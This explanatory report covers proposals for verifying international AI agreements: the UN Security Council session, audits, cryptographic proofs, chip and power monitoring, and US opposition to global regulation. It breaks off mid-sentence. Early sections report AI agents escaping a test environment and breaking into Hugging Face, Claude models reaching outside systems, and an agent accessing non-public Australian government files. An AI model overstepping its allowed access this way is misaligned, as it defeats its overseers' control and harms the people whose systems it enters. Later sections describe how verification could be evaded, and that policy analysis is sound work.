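# What states propose on verification and model access in international AI agreements

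## What is being proposed, and where are states discussing it?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would set common rules for building and using frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The United States and China lead in developing these models. Governments disagree about whether the world needs such rules. Those that want rules disagree about verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule), and about who may examine frontier models and who may use them. Several of these disagreements surfaced in September 2026, when the United Nations (UN) Security Council discussed the subject.

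### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called a ministerial briefing chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. In an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot gave a series of accidents over the summer as the reason. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the closed environment where the American company OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Anthropic, another American developer, reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. Barrot added that it would be naive to think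 governments had heard of every incident. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The Council had discussed AI and heard from company representatives before 2026. Britain held the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea chaired an open debate in September 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that governments could not leave AI development solely to private firms, and published his remarks as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023). The Center on International Cooperation's *From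 the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the 2026 session as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that humans lose control of it.

The Security Council's mandate is international peace and security, so France had to show that AI falls within it. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* worried that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war.

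Four people from outside government briefed the ambassadors, and their requests differed. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes the requests in some detail.

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc also reports a call from him for licensing of frontier AI.
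- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. To these he added common standards for testing models, a notification system for serious incidents, and "evaluation and verification systems" with which states could assess frontier models and verify commitments.
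- Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. He also wanted wider use of open-source tools, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the capability.

Most of this is reporting, in which a company or government decides that an event counts as an incident and tells the others. That can be very useful, but everyone else depends on the honesty and diligence of whoever reports, which was Barrot's complaint. Delangue's traces would go further because outsiders could read the raw record and draw their own conclusions, though only about incidents they had already heard of.

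Amodei's request concerns verification most directly. It covers assessing what a model can do, which requires testing it, and verifying commitments, which may require something quite different, such as evidence that nobody is secretly training a model that the parties agreed not to train. Xinhua does not report whether he thinks an international body, each government for itself, or hired auditors should do either task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes his company, Anthropic, as saying that a halt in development would work only if each developer could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic adds that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and that the world does not have that long.

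The governments' replies differed widely. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), the United States opposed a global regulatory body, China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, Britain said technology companies could not be left to protect the public, and France wanted an international framework to regulate the technology.

### Two kinds of access

"Access" means two things in these debates. Inspection access is permission to examine or test a model, its developer or its data centre, to judge whether the model is safe or whether someone is following a rule. Use access is permission to run a model for one's own purposes, such as defending a network, doing research or selling a product.

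The dispute at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 was over foreign use of American AI models. A week earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger in such models but called the directive "strictly nationalist", SecurityWeek reported. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that both sides gain if their citizens and companies can safely use the best models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Washington could have allowed this without giving foreign inspectors access to Anthropic's computers. Macron made a separate request in September, when he told the UN General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models".

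A state can consistently seek to use foreign AI models while refusing to let foreigners inspect its own. For example, a government whose hospitals run on old software might want the strongest foreign model it can get, to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does, but refuse to admit foreign testers to its military data centre. In July, Hugging Face needed only the first kind of access. Delangue told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because it came with fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This didn't require a right to inspect the Chinese developer.

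Conversely, a government might reasonably want its experts to test a foreign model but not want its citizens to use it, because their questions may reach a foreign company. Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September about sensitive information leaking in this way. In an example from the same article, Anthropic said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had been passing its users' queries on to Claude, and that the material included surveillance video connected with the Chinese military.

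So the secrets at risk differ. Inspection exposes the developer to the inspector, while use exposes the user to whoever runs the model.

The kinds of access are still connected, both through bargaining and for a technical reason. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Use access would then be the reward for compliance. The technical reason is that a trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds them can run the model, given enough computing power. An inspector who left with a copy of the weights would have gained use access too, whatever the agreement said.

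### The forums and what each can decide

In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, saw AI governance moving on three tracks: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new UN processes open to everyone. The forums on these tracks differ greatly in their powers.

Only the Security Council can bind every UN member under the UN Charter, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China both hold a veto, so it is hard to imagine the Council ordering checks on either country's developers against that country's will. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* recounts how the Council has repeatedly debated AI and issued statements. Some statements have come from only part of the Council, such as a joint statement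 by four members in late 2025 that Pytlak mentions in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

All 193 members of the UN General Assembly have a vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on matters like AI are only recommendations. The Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty, which then binds only the states that choose to join. It can also create new bodies, and in August 2025 it created two for AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the general debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

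One of the new bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It assesses the evidence and reports on it, without prescribing policy. Shortly before the Council meeting, it published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the panel concluded that the episode offers no assurance that humans can reliably keep such agents under control. A body of this kind can give governments a shared set of facts, which is very useful when some of them think the danger is a marketing stunt, but it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a model. The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual forum where governments and other participants can air proposals, but it has no power to impose them.

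Outside the UN, the best-known forum is the series of AI summits. The first three, in Britain, South Korea and France, produced only non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His suggestion did not commit any government.

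The G7 brings together seven wealthy democracies and the European Union, but not China. The G20 includes China and the United States, and Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Agreements between leaders in either group are political promises, which they can drop without breaking a treaty.

Two governments negotiating alone can bind each other as tightly as they like without any other state's vote. This matters for frontier AI because the two leading powers could settle a great deal between themselves. Before their presidents met in Washington on 24 September, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Notification is more modest than verification because each side would normally decide for itself what to report.

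States discuss AI in weapons separately, at dedicated conferences that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, covers in its yearbook. The talks concern how armed forces use AI, and an agreement there would not by itself open a commercial developer's frontier model to inspection.

### The Secretary-General's framework and the question of a treaty text

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work toward a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework "backed by independent oversight", in the words of a Xinhua report published by Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Independent oversight could mean a committee that reads companies' reports about themselves, or inspectors with a right to test models before release. The report does not specify which he meant,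 who would do the overseeing, or whether the framework would be binding. Guterres cannot create the framework without the member states. In the same debate, Donald Trump ruled out American support for international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme".

The reports of the September meetings contain calls for a framework but no draft treaty that would make verification of frontier AI binding. Xinhua's account of the Council briefings, the Hürriyet Daily News summary of the governments' replies and the Global Times article on the Assembly debate do not mention any government tabling one. Barrot, who had the most reason to publicize such a draft, described the meeting in his essay as the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time. A draft may still exist, because press reports of speeches can miss a text that a government has circulated quietly or lodged with another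 body. Only the official document records of the forums concerned could settle the point.

The most specific demands for a treaty in these months came from people who cannot formally propose one. Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign launched during the 2025 UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar appeal in September 2026 to the countries that host AI development or are part of its supply chains, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

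### Sovereignty and information control

Two objections come up whenever somebody proposes outside checks, and diplomats often run them together.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over what happens on its own territory. An international body cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Guizhou unless the national government agrees, either case by case or in advance by joining a treaty. Every scheme for inspection access therefore depends on consent, and a state that consents will want to know who the inspectors are, where they may go and whether it can send them home.

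With frontier AI, a government that hosts a developer can invoke sovereignty to keep inspectors out, but a government affected by a foreign company's AI can also invoke it to ask for inspections. The agent that reached non-public Australian files came from an American company. Australia's authority over its own government systems was at stake, but that gave it no right to examine the model responsible. Macron's demand for audits partly reflects this use of sovereignty. He told the Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and should keep the ability to scrutinise independently the systems it uses.

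Information control concerns what an inspector learns, regardless of where the inspection takes place. A state could admit inspectors and still refuse to show them anything. Military secrets include what the armed forces use a model for and how good it is at breaking into networks. Commercial secrets include the weights and the training methods, on which a company may have spent billions. Political secrets are less obvious to readers in democracies. Chen's article called for tighter government supervision of AI to protect political stability at home, and a thorough examination of a model could show which subjects its developer had trained it to avoid, and perhaps on whose instructions. Securing the weights would not protect these political secrets, because a tester can learn a lot about them by asking the model questions.

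## What would have to be checked, and what would the checks reveal?

Before governments can negotiate about inspectors, they have to turn the goal of an agreement into claims that evidence could disprove. An inspector can check, for instance, whether a company trained a model that it failed to declare, but not whether a country is "developing AI safely", because that claim is too broad.

Governments want checks because two rivals may both gain from a deal, but neither knows whether the other will keep its word. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the US vice-president, whether America would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on.

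### From a goal to a checkable claim

Some official commitments do not yet include a claim that could be checked. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

A rule of "no undeclared training run above a set amount of compute" is much easier to check, because people can measure or at least estimate compute, and a run either was declared or wasn't. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose an agreement that restricts the scale of training to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Parties to such a deal would still have to settle whether two runs that build on each other count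 as one, whether military runs count, and which state is responsible for a company that rents its chips abroad.

"No release before testing" needs even more definitions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives a fuller version as an example. A developer would have to run specified tests of how much a new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. Before deploying the model on a large scale, the developer would have to deal with any unmanageable risk the results pointed to, and show by further tests that it had done so. Somebody would have to decide what counts as unmanageable. The word "release" matters too, because a rule about release alone would do little about accidents like the one in July, when agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging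 Face.

The two claims also call for different evidence. A developer that tested a model can produce the results, the test code and the people who ran it, but a country that has done no secret training can't produce anything equivalent, because no documents can rule out another data centre somewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in 2025, lists this uneven burden of proof among the difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

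Baker and colleagues break the job down into what amounts to four questions:

- Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs in the way it describes?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires, such as a passing score on a test?
- Do the declared jobs account for everything that the known data centres did?
- Does anyone have a large stock of chips that the other parties don't know about?

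Even a testing rule needs some evidence about hidden chips, in addition to the first half of this list, because a company could test one model and deploy another that it had trained in secret.

Even with good answers to all four questions, the checks could fail to serve the agreement's purpose. As Baker and colleagues point out, proving that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y on a test, does not show whether X and Y were sensible limits.

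### The Safe AI Forum's three approaches

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* discusses three ways the two countries might check each other. Roughly, inspectors can question people and read their files (oversight-based verification), examine cryptographic evidence about a computation (proof-based), or monitor the machines (infrastructure-based). The twelve authors regard these approaches as complementary. They write as researchers, so the paper commits neither government. They expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, and talks with public authorities and companies.

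*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes similar methods. Independent scientists wrote it, and it carries a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily those of the UN.

### Oversight: people and documents

An audit starts with a list of what the developer must disclose and to whom. The developer then opens its files and systems to the auditors, who run tests, interview staff and compare what they find with what the developer declared. The auditors then state their conclusion and how confident they are in it.

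How much an audit can establish depends on how much the auditors are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different audits can conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that, as well as individual models, auditors examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. This would allow audits to cover accidents like the one in July.

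Interviews and whistleblowing rely on a large violation involving many people. Inspectors might separately ask several engineers what a group of computers was doing in March and look for inconsistent answers. A whistleblower programme gives staff a reason and a safe way to report a breach. Baker and colleagues envision a narrow, non-public channel through which an employee could report an undeclared training run to the verifiers without publishing company secrets. They also consider improved lie detection for interviews, though they warn that others could abuse it.

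Inspectors learn the most from this approach, including things that no meter could record, such as an engineer's explanation of why a company went ahead with a release after a bad test result. It also exposes the host the most, because inspectors will remember the training code and security logs they read, and the host will worry that an intelligence service will question them. Arms inspectors already work under agreed limits on what they may see, a practice called managed access, but those limits must still let them see enough to judge compliance.

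Oversight is the most mature approach because companies and regulators already practise parts of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the EU, the United States and China have passed laws or started initiatives under which oversight bodies conduct audits. The Board adds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

I would be a mistake to assume that domestic audits will work equally well between rival states.

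A domestic regulator can take a company to court for lying, but under a treaty the government itself may have told the company to lie. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues point to security problems and unreliable testimony, and think personnel-based methods are less suited to verifying an agreement on their own, though they note that states could set them up comparatively quickly.

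### Proof: evidence about a computation

Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model can help somebody design a pathogen. China will not hand over the model's weights. The United States will not hand over its test questions, because they reveal what its scientists consider dangerous, and a developer who had them could train the model to pass. An ordinary inspection would force one side to disclose what it wants to keep secret.

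Computer scientists have techniques for this situation. As Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party only the result, in such a way that the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Harack and colleagues describe how two states might use this:

1. While a model trains or runs, the developer's system produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but in practice nobody can find different data that would match it.
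2. The developer's side gives these strings to the verifying state and keeps the data.
3. Later, the developer loads the data into a neutral data centre that both states built and both guard. A computer there recalculates the strings. If they match, the data is what the developer committed to earlier.
4. The verifying state loads its secret tests.
5. Software that both sides have reviewed runs the tests, and only the result leaves the building.

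The inspector might learn only that the model passed, while the weights, the training data and the test questions would in theory all stay secret. But each result reveals some information, and this accumulates over many tests, so the parties would have to agree on how many questions each may ask. They would also need to make sure that a supposed safety test isn't a disguised attempt to extract secrets. Harack and colleagues want more work on "meta-evaluations", which are ways to show that private test code does what its owner claims.

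Part of the necessary hardware exists. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which shields data even from whoever operates the machine. It usually comes with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of which software it is running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A remote verifier can check the signature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, and that it already permits such checks on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, and American officials would face the same problem with Huawei's chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the confidentiality is unlikely to withstand a state's full efforts to break it.

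Researchers are working on alternatives that require less trust in the chip. With recomputation, a verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and checks that the results match the developer's declaration. This is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and the verifier has to distinguish harmless rounding from a false declaration. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, but producing one takes far more computing than the original job, so it is not currently feasible for a whole frontier training run. Both methods were on the programme of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where over 100 researchers and engineers met in May.

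Interest in proof extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is right for narrow statements, but such a proof does not show that nothing else happened. Even a flawless proof about a declared training run provides no evidence about a run that the developer never mentioned.

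### Infrastructure: chips, power and networks

To look for undeclared runs, inspectors need something that a developer can't easily hide or do without. Unlike data and algorithms, large numbers of advanced chips are not easy to copy, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons to build verification around them. Frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, in facilities large enough to detect, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Production is also concentrated in one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

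In the simplest scheme in the brief, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run. The company that rents out the computers confirms that the notice exists before it grants access. The inspector learns who is training a large model and where, but nothing about the model's contents. The scheme gives less assurance when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer is then checking itself.

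Monitoring can go further into the building. Power meters record how much electricity the chips draw over time. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, which helps distinguish between kinds of jobs, since training usually requires a very large group of chips to exchange data constantly. In Baker and colleagues' version, both sides vet the devices, which then compare the traffic with the declared use. Finally, the chips themselves could keep logs of their work for confidential analysis. These logs would provide the most information, so they also raise the most serious security concerns.

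Even a modest list of sites can reveal a country's total computing capacity, which indicates how fast it could develop new models, and the location of a data centre may give away a military customer. An August 2026 proposal in War on the Rocks would have laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters generate tamper-evident records and send narrowly specified ones to a technical secretariat that the two sides govern jointly. The same article concedes that the leader in frontier AI would have little incentive to join if a big enough lead brings a lasting advantage.

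### A worked example

The amount of compute in a training run follows from a simple multiplication:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = operations

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Reaching a limit of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, if each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. Each chip would then perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or roughly 3.1 × 10^21 over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw around 45 megawatts, comparable to the average consumption of tens of thousands of homes.

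A large AI data centre needs big buildings, cooling equipment and a substantial electricity connection, all of which a satellite can photograph. States can therefore assess each other's data centres without permission. But the photographs can't show what the computers are doing. The same halls could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one, or forecast the weather. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

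Even if inspectors know the exact chip count and that the machines ran for 90 days, they still have to estimate utilisation. At 30%, the site would have performed about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is legal, and at 50% about 1.25 × 10^26, which is a violation. The agreement must also specify the kind of operation, since many chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of utilisation, and of the power a given job should use, among the open research problems.

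Ten times as many chips would finish the same run in nine days, so an annual visit to a very large site would be nearly useless without continuous records.

### Why a compute threshold weakens

A threshold on one training run made most sense when developers used nearly all their compute on initial training. They now also use a good deal on later training, in which, for example, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A developer could use 6 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and 5 × 10^25 for later training. Each is below the limit in the example, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it. A rule could count all the compute in a model's history, but inspectors would then need reliable records of that history, including any earlier model the developer built on.

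Compute used to run a model causes a different problem. A model often does better on a hard task if it works for longer or if many copies try it at once, and neither changes the weights. Two countries with identical models could therefore have very different capabilities. The distinction between training and running is also blurry, because the attempts a model learns from are produced by running it. If an inspector sees a data centre running a model all day, it may be serving customers or carrying out one stage of training the model's successor.

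*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because advances in them would otherwise offset the limits on compute. That may well be true, but covering them would make verification much more intrusive. A small team can develop better algorithms without 45 megawatts of power, so inspectors would need to know what the researchers are working on.

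### What existing hardware can verify

Harack and colleagues assess several kinds of agreement, as of 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
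| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are the risk, which the sending state must find tolerable, that the recipient will misuse what it receives. Most of the agreements that states could already verify involve sharing or pooling something. A limit on training runs and a duty to test before release both belong in the fifth row, which covers agreements that states could not verify in 2025.

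The reasons for the five years differ by device. New security features in chips would require cooperation from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and it would then take several more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A foreign government would also struggle to confirm that a finished chip contains nothing unwelcome, because the techniques that might reveal its full structure would destroy it. Devices outside the chip, such as network monitors, can use older and simpler components that both sides could inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time of doing so at scale. I think the estimate of several months probably applies to early versions.

 

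Their "no" for 2025 rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. States content to monitor only large civilian sites could start with less. The "yes" depends on political will, and the five years begin only once governments make the effort.

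Other experts are less confident. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, said that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence did not yet exist.

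### Six layers, and the weaknesses that remain

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using six at once: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and the states' own intelligence work. They intend each method, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own.

As an illustration, if each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But failures are often related. Staff who are loyal or frightened enough to keep quiet would defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and a weakness in a common component could affect several devices. The chance of missing a violation would therefore be higher than one in 64, though probably still much lower than with any single layer.

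The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Hidden chips remain a problem for every layer, as do tests that fail to reveal what a model can do. Current methods for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to compensate for those failed tests.

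An agreement can define refusing a visit or switching off a meter as a breach. Inspectors then don't always have to catch the underlying violation, because a state with something to hide may obstruct them instead. This works best if refusals are rare. If a government regularly turns inspectors away to protect legitimate military secrets, another refusal is only weak evidence of a violation.

Verification can also do harm. Someone abroad might be able to switch off a chip that reports on its own use, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the system.

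The Oxford report, the RAND paper and the UN brief agree on a lot, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND studies, and he, Baker and Harack took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief. The RAND paper had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared. Trials by engineers who want a verification system to fail would be better evidence than further agreement among its designers.

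Some people in the industry want governments to pay for that work. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

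## Why does the United States oppose a global regulator, and which checks does it accept?

Outside checks on frontier AI depend heavily on American consent because many of the leading developers are American. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, but at home it works with developers on testing new models, and the president has signed an accord with six companies that includes outside audits.

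Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has delivered much of the US message abroad. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The accidents of that summer did not change the US position, which Trump and Kratsios both restated in New York in September. In November Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

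Trump complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and a week later he ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So when American officials reject control of superintelligence, they mean AI in general, not only a future machine far cleverer than people.

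### The arguments

Kratsios's main argument to the Council in 2026 was that the right to make rules belongs to national governments. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*), and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. He also said the administration's primary responsibility was to ensure that advances benefit American citizens (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

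This argument has some force. If a world body blocked the sale of a model that speeds up drug discovery because it can also provide detailed information about toxins, Americans who lost a treatment as a result could not vote the regulator out. But the same reasoning also counts against relying on national legislatures, because some of the harm falls on people in other countries, who cannot vote for them. When an OpenAI agent reached non-public Australian files, for example, the Australians affected could not vote out the US Congress.

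Trump put more weight on the race with China. He told the Assembly that the United States leads "by a lot" and that whoever wins in AI wins outright. Global Times quoted him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has argued that the country must not fall behind, though he wants to keep the ability to intervene, as reported in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

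International rules could threaten a country's lead in AI. Limits on training would slow the leader most, since it would otherwise move fastest, and inspectors might take its secrets back to their own countries. Trump's remarks concern the limits on training, but the risk of inspectors taking secrets matters more for verification. Both objections depend on the lead lasting, because a country that expects to be overtaken has more to gain from rules that slow everyone.

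American officials have come close to making a common argument against early regulation, that nobody understands a new technology well enough to write good rules for it. Kratsios accepted that AI is advancing rapidly, but said this was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures around it. Trump was more dismissive. According to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, he said that the people who now warn of AI killing everyone had earlier predicted death from global warming within 12 years.

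If the warnings are false, checks waste money, but if the technology is poorly understood, a government should be wary of detailed permanent rules and might want more testing, including of foreign models, to learn about it. Agreeing on definitions would also be difficult. The administration's order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on a similar definition with governments that have good reason to want a different one.

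Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* describes the alternative Kratsios offered the Council as "an open, cooperative ecosystem built on sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". Each country would run its own data centres, write its own laws, and share what it learned with others. In 2025 he had similarly preferred cooperation among like-minded nations. This could be quite attractive to a small state seeking use access, since it might buy American technology and run it on its own soil, but it would get no inspection access to the American developer.

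### A regulator and an inspector are different things

Trump and Kratsios used phrases such as "global regulator", "global governance" and "globalist scheme of control", which describe a body that would make rules for everybody. An inspectorate can be much more limited. Two governments could agree on a cap on training runs and then count each other's chips, without giving any world body the power to make rules. Kratsios's argument about national authority does not really apply to such a deal, since American representatives would have approved it.

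The American statements leave some room for verification between states, although the reported passages contain no offer to admit foreign inspectors. Trump's wording in Shenzhen was broader than Kratsios's in New York, because Trump also opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which could cover almost any check that delays a release. It would be unwise to read too much into his exact words, but a negotiator looking for an opening would do better with Kratsios's statement.

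Kratsios did tell the Council that the government already supports some checks. It has worked with developers to test what new models can do, set up clearinghouses where organisations coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws police and prosecutors can use against harmful uses of AI. Trump has said the Department of Justice could monitor the technology if necessary. He was also considering a 10-member committee on AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

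These measures fit with what Kratsios called "permissionless innovation", in which a developer may release a product without first asking the state. The government can learn about a model before its release and prosecute somebody afterwards. A binding rule of "no release before testing" would differ because it would make a developer wait until the tests were complete.

### The White House Accord

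On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

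The signatories describe four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

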